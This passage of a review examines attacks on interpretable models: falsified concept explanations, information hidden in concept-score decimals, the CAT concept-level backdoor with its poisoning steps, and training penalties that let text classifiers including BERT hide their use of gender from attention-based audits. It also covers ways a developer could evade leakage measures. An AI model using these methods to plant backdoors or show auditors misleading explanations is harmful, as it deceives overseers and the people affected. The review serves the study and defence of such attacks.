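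A defence that keeps the prediction correct can make false concepts easier to display. One example is RNPC, the model in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025). RNPC recognises attributes such as colour and shape, and uses the probabilities of different combinations to choose a class. It works somewhat like an error-correcting code. If the valid combinations for any two classes differ in at least d attributes, the model can assign a combination with up to (d − 1)/2 wrong attributes, rounded down, to the nearest class.

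One example is a no-entry sign, which is red and circular with a slash. If an attacker makes the model detect blue instead of red, "blue, circle, slash" is still closer to a no-entry sign than to anything else, so the prediction stays the same. In a test that involved adding up rows of five handwritten digits, the model's accuracy stayed above 80% under an attack on one digit, while the accuracy of an earlier version without the correction fell below 40%. However, the attack still worked on the attribute it targeted, where accuracy fell to nearly 0% at large attack budgets.

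This is useful to someone who only needs to know what the sign is. But it also helps an attacker who wants false reasons with a right answer. Such an attacker normally has to avoid changing the answer, and here the model already keeps it unchanged. The reader can still notice that a no-entry sign shouldn't be blue, or that the digits don't add up to the displayed sum. Such contradictions are harder to spot when many combinations of concepts are compatible with the same answer, as they are for knees. Chen and Zhao also found that on real traffic signs, attacking one attribute often corrupted others, though adversarial training reduced this problem.

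Another defence of the answer, SPECTRA, claims a much larger improvement. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, describes attacks on the concept layer as previously unexplored, although Sinha and colleagues had published theirs several years earlier. SPECTRA adds a training term that rewards the model if the concept scores would have to move a long way before the answer changed. With a linear output layer, the distance from the predicted species y to a rival t is

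(score of y − score of t) / ‖w_t − w_y‖

where w_y and w_t are the two species' lists of concept weights. According to the abstract, SPECTRA raises the smallest successful change from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the original.

The figure of 4,200 cannot be a distance between concept scores. The model has 312 scores, each between 0 and 1, so two sets of scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. Nor can the model be so robust that no possible change would succeed. If it gives two photographs different answers, replacing one photograph's scores with the other's changes the answer, and this changes the scores by a distance of at most 17.7. A model that gave every photograph the same answer would have little chance of reaching the reported accuracy of 61.6% on 15 species.

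The cause may be the published algorithm's formula, which makes every other species tie just behind the attacker's chosen one. The attacker only needs the chosen species to score highest, so the formula can give a much longer move than necessary. It can give enormous values if the weights of different species become very similar, which could happen under a training term that rewards large values without limit.

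The claim about accuracy doesn't hold either. In Sridhar's own table, the model with a distance of 4,249.58 has 61.6% accuracy, 10.6 percentage points below the undefended model's 72.2%. The setting Sridhar recommends has 70.2% accuracy and a distance of 14.30.

Even the distance of 14.30 is doubtful. It is equivalent to switching about 204 of the 312 concepts completely on or off. Opsahl and Antun explain that the 312 concepts encode 28 attributes, such as wing colour, with one entry for each possible value. If each attribute had only one value per photograph, two birds could differ in at most 56 entries, a distance of about 7.5. Replacing all of one bird's concepts with another's would then be a much smaller change than the supposed minimum.

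SPECTRA might still make answers somewhat more stable, and Sridhar shows two altered photographs that fool the undefended model but not the defended one. A convincing test would attack the pixels of many photographs, count how often the answer changes, and report changes to the concepts separately. If SPECTRA does make the answer less sensitive to the concept scores, an attacker can falsify more concepts before the answer changes.

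### Concepts scored by vision-language models

In many newer CBMs, a language model proposes the concepts, and a vision-language model such as CLIP, which has learned to match images with text, scores how well each one fits the image. People therefore don't need to label concepts. Nobody seems to have published an attack that falsifies these models' displayed concepts without changing the prediction.

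The closest result is X-Shift, an attack on CLIP itself introduced in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026). It moves the highlighted regions of CLIP's heat maps while preserving the predicted label, and it worked on three versions of CLIP and several collections of photographs. The result doesn't carry over directly to CBMs, because their explanations name concepts instead of highlighting parts of an image. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that attackers might also target the automatic generation and labelling of concepts.

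An erasure attack on such a model should be easy to set up, since its concept scores have gradients, like those of earlier CBMs. Judging the result would be harder because, without human labels for each image, researchers would need another way to establish which concepts were true before the attack.

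## Concept bottlenecks: hidden information and poisoned training data

A CBM can also mislead on unaltered images because of how it was trained. Its concept scores may encode information beyond the concepts they are named after. Or someone may have tampered with the training data so that a particular combination of concepts produces an answer they chose.

### How a score can carry more than its name

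Most CBMs give a concept a soft score, such as 0.73 for "black wing", rather than a yes or no, and the output layer uses the exact number. The decimals can encode other information besides the model's confidence, but a reader will take 0.73 to mean that the model is fairly sure about the wing.

Suppose a model has to distinguish twenty equally common species, ten of which have black wings, and "black wing" is its only concept. Knowing the wing colour narrows the choice to ten species. But an encoder that recognises the species could give the black-winged ones scores of 0.70, 0.71 and so on up to 0.79, and the others scores from 0.20 to 0.29. The first decimal then shows whether the wing is black, and the second shows which of the ten species it is.

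Even a linear output layer can read this code. If s is the score and m_k is the value reserved for species k, the layer can give species k a total of

2 m_k s − m_k²

This total is highest for the species whose reserved value is closest to s. The model names every bird correctly, and its concept is also always right at the usual threshold of 0.5. But the displayed reason, a black wing, is not enough to identify a single species. An expert would expose the problem by confirming the black wing and setting the score to 1, because the model would then name the species whose reserved value is 0.79, whatever bird is in the photograph.

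### Leakage without an attacker

Ordinary training produces less tidy versions of this code. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a CBM to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Its two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a model that used only their meaning would be right 50% of the time, but the CBM was right 69% of the time.

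This was a sequential model, so its encoder had learned the concepts without seeing the answers. Information leaked because a soft score reflects how far an image is from counting as a 4, and that distance differs among the other digits. The scores for "is a 4" closely followed the main direction of variation among the images, and that direction alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

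Soft scores can carry extra information even when the concepts are meaningless. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of four digits at random and used each division as a concept. With 100 such concepts, accuracy on the odd-or-even task was 78.3% using the true yes-or-no labels and 92.4% using the soft scores.

The most worrying experiment for an auditor left a relevant concept off the list. Each example had three independent coordinates, and the right answer was "yes" if at least two were positive. The model had concepts only for the signs of the first two coordinates. The third coordinate decides the answer only when the first two signs differ, so someone who knew just the two true labels could be right at most 75% of the time. Unless training put a heavy weight on the concepts, a jointly trained CBM exceeded 90% because its two concept scores also contained information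 about the third coordinate.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept, but the slot didn't reliably learn it, and the labelled concepts still leaked information. They also tested a method that makes the concept representations uncorrelated. They could still predict each concept from the representations of the others, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

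In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by training models on knee X-rays with one concept at a time. They compared these models with a predictor that received the true label for the same concept. The table shows the error in the severity grade, with the range across the ten concepts. In independent training, the output layer learns from the true concept labels.

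| Training | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True labels, no encoder | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with one concept did almost as well as one with all ten, so the single score must have carried much more information than its name suggests. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended. They consider the sequential model similar to the predictor with true labels, but the sequential model did at least as well for every concept and usually slightly better. This fits the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found in sequential training.

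Margeloiu and colleagues also made heat maps of the pixels that influenced each bird concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the legs, even with independent training. They concede that the heat-map methods may be unsuitable for concepts. Another likely cause is that birds of the same species share concept labels, so an encoder can recognise the species from the whole bird and infer the leg colour from the species, even though leg colour is supposed to be a reason for the species prediction.

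### Measuring and reducing leakage

Accuracy does not reveal leakage, as the twenty-species example shows. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose measuring it with information theory. Their main measure, the concepts-task leakage score, is

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, I(ĉ, y) is how much of it the model's concept score removes, and I(c, y) is how much the true label removes. With twenty equally common species, H(y) is log₂ 20, about 4.32 bits. The true label for "black wing" removes one bit and the coded score removes all 4.32, so the CTL is about 0.77. A second measure applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts, to detect scores that carry information about each other.

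Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on computer-drawn shapes, both of which got essentially all the concepts and answers right. When the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true values, one model stayed accurate, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The CTL distinguished the two models. Across eight data settings, its correlation with this kind of loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation was weakest on skin lesions, one of the two sets of real photographs, so the evidence for the measure is weaker in the kind of application where it matters most.

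They also identify several causes of leakage. It increased when training put too little weight on the concepts, when the scores could take more values than the labels, and when the output layer was too simple for the task. Leaving out relevant concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. For example, if a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, the right treatment may depend on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts describe. Parisini and colleagues advise developers to check first whether the true concept labels are enough to predict the answer. If they aren't, and no further labels are available, a CBM doesn't suit the task.

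The most reliable remedy is to train the two parts independently and round the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach the output layer. Such a model has no leakage by Parisini and colleagues' definition. But rounding can greatly reduce accuracy, as Opsahl and Antun found with birds. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a less drastic remedy. An ordinary CBM predicts each concept from that concept's internal representation, and the proposed model also learns to predict the representation from the concept. If the second prediction is accurate, the representation contains little besides the concept.

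Some designers allow leakage on purpose, and one 2026 paper is titled *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Concept embedding models replace each score with a list of numbers, which leaves room for information that the concepts lack. Parisini and colleagues note that one such model was about as accurate on birds after its designers removed up to 90% of the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues see a use for soft scores in development, because a model that does much better with them than with yes-or-no labels probably has the wrong concepts. This gives developers a good reason to study leakage, but it doesn't help someone who has to rely on the displayed concepts.

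### Leakage on purpose

Nobody in these experiments was trying to hide anything, but a developer could use the same effect to do so. If the law forbade a model from using a patient's sex, the developer could leave sex off the concept list, train the model jointly with little weight on the concepts, and show the regulator a list of permitted reasons. This would be technically the same as the missing-concept experiment. A careless developer could produce an identical model, so an auditor could not infer intent from the model.

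None of these leakage studies tests such a developer. Parisini and colleagues mention that leakage can make backdoors easier, but their experiments include no attacker. Still, the leakage in these studies arose by accident, which shows that hiding a forbidden attribute would take little skill.

A determined developer could probably also evade the measures. The CTL examines one score at a time, and its companion examines two. A developer could hide one bit in whether the last digits of two scores are both odd or both even, rather than one of each, so neither score would reveal anything extra on its own. The output layer could also learn to behave normally when it receives the exact zeros and ones of an expert's corrections, so those corrections would expose nothing. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that good behaviour after corrections does not rule out leakage.

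Rounding the concept values would destroy a code hidden in their decimals, but a malicious encoder could still send a signal through an incorrect concept prediction. One deliberate error among 112 bird concepts adds less than one percentage point to the error rate, and even good bird models get about 3% of concepts wrong. The best-known backdoor for CBMs similarly uses a pattern of yes-or-no concepts as its signal.

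### CAT: a backdoor made of concepts

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) present CAT, short for concept-level backdoor attack, in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*. The attacker tampers with the training labels but not the photographs.

1. Choose a target class, such as one bird species.
2. Fit a simple classifier that separates this class from the others by their concept labels. The concepts with the smallest weights become the trigger, because changes to them attract the least attention.
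3. Pick a random share of the training images from other classes and overwrite their labels for the trigger concepts. If most concept labels in the data are 0, set the trigger concepts to 1, and otherwise set them to 0.
4. Change the class label of these images to the target class.

A developer who trains a CBM on these data gets a model that associates the trigger pattern with the target class. An improved version, CAT+, builds the trigger one concept at a time. At each step it tries setting every concept to 0 and to 1, and keeps the option with the highest value of

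Z = p(p − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the target class's share of the training data, and p is its share among the examples with the chosen concept value. The trigger therefore consists of the concept values most closely associated with the target class.

Lai and colleagues used 20 of 116 concepts as the trigger for birds and 17 of 85 for a set of animal photographs. The success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is present. Before the attack, accuracy on clean images was 80.7% for birds and 84.7% for animals. After the attack, accuracy was almost the same for CAT and CAT+.

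| Images | Poisoned share of training data | Clean accuracy, CAT+ | Success, CAT | Success, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2% | 80.3% | 24.4% | 77.7% |
| Birds | 5% | 78.8% | 35.9% | 87.5% |
| Birds | 10% | 75.5% | 59.3% | 93.0% |
| Animals | 2% | 82.9% | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| Animals | 5% | 80.6% | 50.0% | 45.4% |
| Animals | 10% | 77.0% | 64.8% | 65.3% |

The bird species in the table was an unusually easy target for CAT+. When Lai and colleagues repeated the 10% attack on fifty species, it was the second easiest, and the success rate of CAT+ ranged from 0.03% to 95%. The average was about 34% for CAT+ and 31% for CAT, so the improved version was hardly better overall.

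These tests also put the trigger directly into the concept scores. A real attacker can usually submit only a photograph, so the photograph has to make the encoder produce the trigger. Lai and colleagues built a preliminary network that alters photographs to do this. It produced the trigger 72% of the time, and CAT's success rate on birds fell from 59.3% to 53.3%. They acknowledge that the altered photographs don't yet look enough like the originals.

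When the backdoor fires, the display shows the trigger. With CAT on birds, it lists all twenty trigger concepts as present, although most have little to do with the target species. Many bird concepts are alternative values of the same attribute, so the list could include several wing colours at once. The explanation is faithful, since these concepts did cause the answer, but it describes the bird incorrectly.

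Lai and colleagues tested whether people would notice the trigger. Three computer vision experts each looked at 60 lists of concepts, half of which contained a trigger, and were right 52%, 48% and 48% of the time, no better than guessing. One flagged almost every list and another almost none. But Lai and colleagues told the experts not to rely on the photographs or the class labels, so the test left out the most obvious check, comparing the concepts with the bird. GPT-4 Vision, an older model that did receive the photographs, was right only 43% to 48% of the time.

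Neural Cleanse, a detector that tries to reconstruct the trigger, wrongly flagged two species and missed the real target. It looks for patterns in pixels, and CAT doesn't use any. Checking the training labels might work better, because every poisoned example has the same values for twenty concepts.

### ConceptGuard and its guarantee

Largely the same team proposed a defence called ConceptGuard in *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It divides the concepts into groups with similar wording, trains a separate classifier on each group, and combines their predictions by vote. A trigger spread over several groups should be much less effective, because no classifier receives all of it.

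With 5% of the training data poisoned, using four groups cut the success rate on birds from 44.7% to 11.6% for CAT and from 89.7% to 17.2% for CAT+. On animals, using six groups cut it from 48.2% to 13.7% for CAT and from 63.8% to 9.2% for CAT+. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same or rose. However, the defence's effect varies erratically with the number of groups. On animals, four groups gave no protection against CAT, and five made CAT+ slightly more successful than without the defence. A defender who doesn't know the attack would have trouble choosing the right number.

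ConceptGuard also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Each trigger concept belongs to one group, so a trigger of t concepts can corrupt at most t classifiers. Each corrupted classifier can switch its vote from the right answer to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. The answer is therefore safe as long as t is no more than half the winner's lead.

With four groups, the lead is at most four votes, so the guarantee covers at most two trigger concepts, but the attack on birds used twenty. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the attacks in the experiments, and the only evidence that ConceptGuard stops them is empirical.

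CAT also changes the class labels of the poisoned images, and every group's classifier learns from those labels. This leaves another gap in the proof, which treats a classifier as unaffected if its group contains no trigger concept. At best, the guarantee compares the model with one trained on the same wrong labels, not with one trained on clean data.

### Are labelled concepts safer than prototypes?

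After their attacks on prototype networks, Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering CBMs for secure applications. They point out that CBMs have no projection step, so an attacker can't replace the concepts the way their own attack replaced birds with cars. They also expect backdoors to be easier to discover, because a person can compare a named concept with the image. They argue that a restricted set of concepts limits the shortcuts a model can learn, or at least means that any shortcut has a name.

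The point about projection is right for CBMs with human labels. An auditor can measure how often "black wing" is correct, but only with freshly labelled images. This is an advantage over prototypes, which have no stated meaning to test.

The argument about shortcuts is much weaker, because leakage lets a model use information outside the listed concepts, and leaving concepts out tends to make leakage worse. In the missing-concept experiment, restricting the concepts removed the third coordinate from the display, but the model still used it.

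CAT showed that CBMs can have backdoors a year before Baniecki and Biecek wrote that no work on attacking CBMs exists. It also partly supports their argument. CAT leaves a list of false concepts that a careful reader could compare with the photograph, while the disguised backdoor in PIP-Net left the explanation nearly unchanged. The success rates of the two attacks aren't comparable, because the PIP-Net triggers were in the images and most of the CAT triggers were in the concept scores.

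A harder test would combine a backdoor with leakage. A developer could train a CBM so that a mark in the image shifts the concept scores enough to change the answer, but never moves a score across 0.5. Every named concept would still match the photograph, so the comparison that Baniecki and Biecek rely on would not reveal the backdoor. CAT does not do this, and rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would block it.

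## Attention: hiding a classifier's use of gender

A developer can hide a forbidden feature more easily in an attention model than in a CBM, because the displayed weights only partly determine the answer. Pruthi and colleagues trained text classifiers that used a person's gender to predict their occupation while giving words like "she" almost no attention. People who read the highlighted biographies never suspected that the classifiers used gender.

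### Why people read the weights as reasons

Write hₜ for a simple attention model's representation of word t, and αₜ for the word's weight, which the model calculates by comparing hₜ with a learned query. For a choice between two answers, the output layer has parameters θ and computes

score = θ · (Σₜ αₜ hₜ) = Σₜ αₜ (θ · hₜ)

The right-hand side splits the score into one contribution per word, equal to the word's attention weight multiplied by θ · hₜ. The display shows only the weight. Suppose "medicine" has a weight of 0.60 and a θ · hₜ of 0.5, while "she" has a weight of 0.02 and a θ · hₜ of 30. Then "medicine" contributes 0.30 and "she" contributes 0.60, although the highlighting makes "medicine" look thirty times as important.

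Researchers often read attention weights as reasons anyway. In a 2019 study of gender bias in classifiers that predict occupations from biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues audited them by looking at the attention on words like "she", and wrote that the weights "indicate which tokens are most predictive". Pruthi and colleagues used the same biographies in their main experiment.

### Is attention an explanation?

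In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the assumption that attention weights explain a model's predictions. They argued that if this is true, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

Most of their models used a bidirectional LSTM, an encoder that reads the text in both directions and carries information from word to word. They compared the attention weights with two other measures, the gradient (how much the output responds to a small change in a word) and the effect of deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had a τ of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with the effects of deletion. On messages about hockey or baseball, τ with the gradients was only about 0.1. With an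 encoder that processed each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both tasks.

Jain and Wallace then kept everything else in the trained model fixed and replaced the weights. They looked for weights α̃ that

maximise the distance between α̃ and α, while changing the output by at most 0.01

In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". The replacement weights emphasised "was" and gave practically the same output. Similar replacements existed for many texts in every data set. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records, where changing the weights changed the prediction for patients with the disease, probably because the prediction depends on a few telling words.

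In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, ignoring the encoder and asking only whether the weights rank by importance the representations that the attention layer receives. Their main models weighted the sentences of a document, usually ten or fewer. Serrano and Smith removed the sentence with the highest weight, rescaled the other weights and checked whether the answer changed, then did the same with a random sentence. In 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the answer. Some of these cases don't count against the weights, since several sentences may each be enough to show that a text is about sport.

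They also removed items one at a time, in ranked order, until the answer changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Both papers' results therefore suggest that the encoder, which mixes information from different words, is a large part of the problem.

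Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the replaced weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted these by hand, separately for each text, and the trained model never produces them. A film review has 179 words on average and the output is a single number, so many combinations of weights can be expected to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

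They proposed four tests. One replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones, which barely affected performance on two news tasks. The weights on those tasks can't explain much, because the model hardly needs them. Another trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the large changes that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

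In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights from a trained model to a much simpler model that processes each word in isolation. If the weights identify important words, they should help the simpler model. In the fourth test, they trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. The table shows the simple model's F1 scores with weights from different sources.

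| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, so they carry information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were much worse guides on three of the four. But the adversary classified long film reviews about as well as the original model (F1 scores of 0.905 and 0.902), even though its attention was very different (a distance of 0.615 from the original's, where the maximum is about 0.693).

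Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. Attention can still provide a plausible explanation, but they say their adversarial models should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from it. An auditor wants a faithful one, so for auditing they concede the main point. They also make the problem worse by showing that a working model can produce the misleading weights, which had previously been inserted by hand.

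Later work narrowed the dispute but didn't end it. According to the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), one evaluation found that attention agrees with other importance measures and with human judgement when a task involves two texts, such as a passage and a question, but isn't faithful when there is only one. Predicting an occupation from a biography involves only one text. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for words should use attention when researchers have designed other methods for that purpose. But those methods are post-hoc, so switching to them gives up the supposed advantage of a built-in explanation.

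### Penalising attention to forbidden words

Pruthi and colleagues asked what a developer could do with a list of words that the model should appear to ignore. The developer adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the total attention on the forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is about 0.72 when those words receive 51.4% of the attention and about 0.013 when they receive 1.3%. It grows without limit as a approaches 100%. The penalty applies only to attention on these words, not to their use, and the ordinary part of the objective still rewards accuracy. The model therefore does best if it keeps using the words and moves the attention elsewhere.

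BERT, the largest model in the experiments, has twelve attention heads in each layer, and each head computes its own attention weights. The developer can penalise the average over the heads, but an auditor might look at each head separately. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also tried penalising whichever head gave the forbidden words the most attention. The two measures differ widely even in an ordinarily trained BERT, where gender words received 13.9% of the attention on average but 99.7% in the head that attended to them most.

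In the main task, the classifier reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. More than 80% of the surgeons in the data were men. The researchers discarded 90% of the biographies of female surgeons and male non-surgeons to make gender even more predictive. Their models reached 96.4% accuracy with gender words and 93.8% when those words were anonymised. The table gives the results for each model with λ = 1. The embedding model applies attention directly to individual words, and the BERT row gives the highest attention of any head.

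| Model | Accuracy without gender words | Accuracy, ordinary training | Attention on gender words | Accuracy, with penalty | Attention on gender words, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.8% | 96.3% | 51.4% | 96.2% | 1.3% |
| LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.7% | under 0.01% |
| BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% | under 0.001% |

The models' attention to gender words almost disappeared, but their accuracy stayed two or three percentage points above what they could reach without those words. This gap is the evidence that they still used gender. It is small because the rest of the biography is usually enough to identify the occupation.

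A second task gives stronger evidence that the models still use the words they appear to ignore. Pruthi and colleagues labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female solely by their pronouns, so a model that uses the pronouns can get every biography right. Without the pronouns, the best model reached only 72.8% accuracy. With the penalty, all three models reached at least 99% accuracy while giving the pronouns less than 1% of their attention.

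The method did not work for every model in a sentiment task, where the researchers attached a random Wikipedia sentence to each film review and forbade attention to any word of the review. BERT still got about 90% right, and its highest attention on the review fell from 96.2% to under 0.001%. But the embedding model's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, no better than guessing, and the LSTM's fell from 76.9% to 61.0%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that these models were too small to classify the reviews accurately while keeping attention off the forbidden words. The proportion of forbidden words may also have mattered, since the reviews made up 45.5% of the text, while gender words made up only 6.5% of the occupation biographies. A few pronouns that all mean the same thing are presumably easier to hide than the varied wording of a review.

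They call this the only exception, but their table contains another possible one. The task was to predict from a recommendation letter whether a university admitted a student, and the forbidden words were the student's rank and percentile. Under the strong penalty, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 74.2%, about the same as the 74.7% it reached without those words. The model may have stopped using the forbidden words, in which case its attention weights were no longer misleading.

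The attack also works on models that generate text, where people take attention to show which input word produced each output word. In English-to-German translation, the penalty cut the attention on the matching English words from 20.6% to 7.0%, while the translation score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. A stronger penalty cut attention to 1.1% and the score to 20.6, still above the 18.5 of a model that gave every word equal attention.

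### How the information still gets through

The LSTM's recurrent encoder can pass gender information to permitted words before the model applies attention. To check this, Pruthi and colleagues set the manipulated LSTM's remaining attention on pronouns to exactly zero in the pronoun task. The model still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly.

The embedding model cannot pass information about the pronouns to other words' representations, because each representation depends on one word alone. When the researchers set its attention on the pronouns to zero, accuracy dropped to about 50%. The model had therefore relied entirely on the pronouns, despite giving them tiny attention weights. It had compensated for those weights by making the pronouns' vectors much larger.

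The occupation task shows how large the compensation has to be. The attention on gender words fell from 51.4% to 1.3%, about a 40-fold cut. A word contributes its weight multiplied by its vector, so a vector 40 times as long restores the original contribution:

0.514 × 1 ≈ 0.013 × 40

The other words gain the attention that the gender words lose. Their share roughly doubles, so their vectors would have to shrink by half to keep the whole sum unchanged. This model also uses each word's vector to calculate its attention weight, so a longer vector could increase that weight. The model can avoid this if the vector grows in a direction that affects the output layer but not the comparison with the query.

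Anyone who has the model's parameters can easily detect this trick. An auditor could multiply each weight by the length of its vector or, better, use the formula above to calculate each word's full contribution to the score. This would expose the pronouns in the embedding model but not in the LSTM, because there the contributions would come from the neighbouring words that now carry the information.

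It is less clear how BERT does it. Pruthi and colleagues blocked the forbidden and permitted words from exchanging information, so BERT could not use the LSTM's method. Larger vectors alone seem an unlikely explanation, since they would have to grow about 100,000-fold to offset a fall in attention from 99.7% to under 0.001%. The researchers report that models learn other workarounds, which vary with the random starting point of training. In some text-generating models, for example, the attention ended up one or two positions away from the matching word, and in others it all went to the first position. An auditor who learned to recognise one workaround could therefore miss others.

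### What readers concluded

Pruthi and colleagues showed biographies with highlighted words to three graduate students who did not know about the research. The students saw 50 predictions from each of three LSTMs, each about 96% accurate, and said whether they thought gender had influenced each prediction. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the model's predictions.

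| Attention | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Average trust, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

The two manipulated models hid gender equally well, but the students trusted only the one trained with the penalty. The adversary is trained to move attention as far as possible from the original, usually by putting nearly all of it on a single uninformative word, which looks strange. The penalty method doesn't penalize attention on useful words such as "medicine", so the highlights look like sensible reasons for the prediction.

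The trust scores are weak evidence because each of the three students gave only one rating per model. The averages of 3.00 and 2.67 correspond to totals of 9 and 8, a difference of a single point. The figure of 0% also follows almost directly from the instructions. Students read that the highlighted words were thought to be responsible for the prediction, and that "no" meant they had no reason to suspect gender. With no gender word highlighted, "no" was the natural answer, and the students agreed with one another almost perfectly. The study shows that people who take the highlights at face value will miss the bias, but it didn't measure how well an auditor who also tested the model would do.

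Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with the simple model might not help such an auditor much. The penalty keeps the attention on useful words, so the weights should still guide the simple model fairly well. An embedding model gets 93.8% of occupations right without any gender words, and an auditor could easily attribute a shortfall of two or three points to the model's simplicity. Pruthi and colleagues did not try this test.

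Attention weights may not be much use to readers even when nobody has manipulated them. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention agrees well with other importance measures. They still concluded from experiments with people that attention does not work as an explanation for building trust in a model.

### Making attention more stable

Several researchers have tried to make attention less sensitive to small changes. *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an ordinary classifier that was 99.9% confident that "This film is just plain horrible" is negative. Changing "film" to "movie" and "horrible" to "terrible" shifted the classifier's attention and made it call the sentence positive.

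Their replacement for ordinary attention has to meet three conditions:

- The predictions stay close to those of the ordinary attention model.
- The words with the highest weights are mostly the same as before.
- Small changes to the weights barely change the prediction.

Replacing one word in a short film review with a synonym moved BERT's ordinary attention by a distance of 0.315 but, as intended, moved the new attention by less than 0.00001. The F1 score fell only from 0.912 to 0.907. The new attention also matched or beat every alternative on three measures of interpretability.

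The third condition is odd for an explanation, though. When Jain and Wallace could change the weights without changing the prediction, they treated it as a warning sign. Here the training rewards that result, at least for small changes. Hu and colleagues write that ideally the prediction would not change however far the weights moved, but then the weights would have no influence on the answer.

The second condition also does not protect against a dishonest developer, because it uses the existing attention as the standard. If a developer has already trained the model to give "she" no weight, the repair will preserve that. The manipulated weights may even look very stable, since a weight that is always close to zero varies little. Hu and colleagues tested random starting points, noise and synonyms, which are all accidental disturbances.

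The same six researchers later turned to vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Their method adds random noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images), and passes the result to the transformer. Removing the noise also tends to remove an attacker's changes. They call a model faithful if changing the image by up to a certain amount leaves the most important patches and the predictions mostly the same.

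They attacked images with a budget of 8/255 and compared the model's heat maps with the outlines of the objects. The best earlier method marked 73% of pixels correctly and the repaired version 76%. This comparison gives higher scores to maps that cover the object, whether or not the model used it, so an accurate heat map would score poorly if the model relied on the background.

Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the general trend. Their figures for that method were 73% without the repair and 77% with it. However, these heat maps combine attention with gradients, and the evidence that the repair helps attention alone is mixed. When Kurek and colleagues used the raw attention weights, the repair raised the share of correct pixels from 64% to 67% in one transformer and lowered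 it from 66% to 60% in another.

The theory also has problems. Kurek and colleagues found a counterexample to one of the original theorems and considered the proof of another insufficient, though they offer corrected versions of both. They also point out that the definition covers only stability, so they would call these models "robust" rather than "faithful". That seems right, because a model can give the same wrong explanation for every slightly altered copy of an image.

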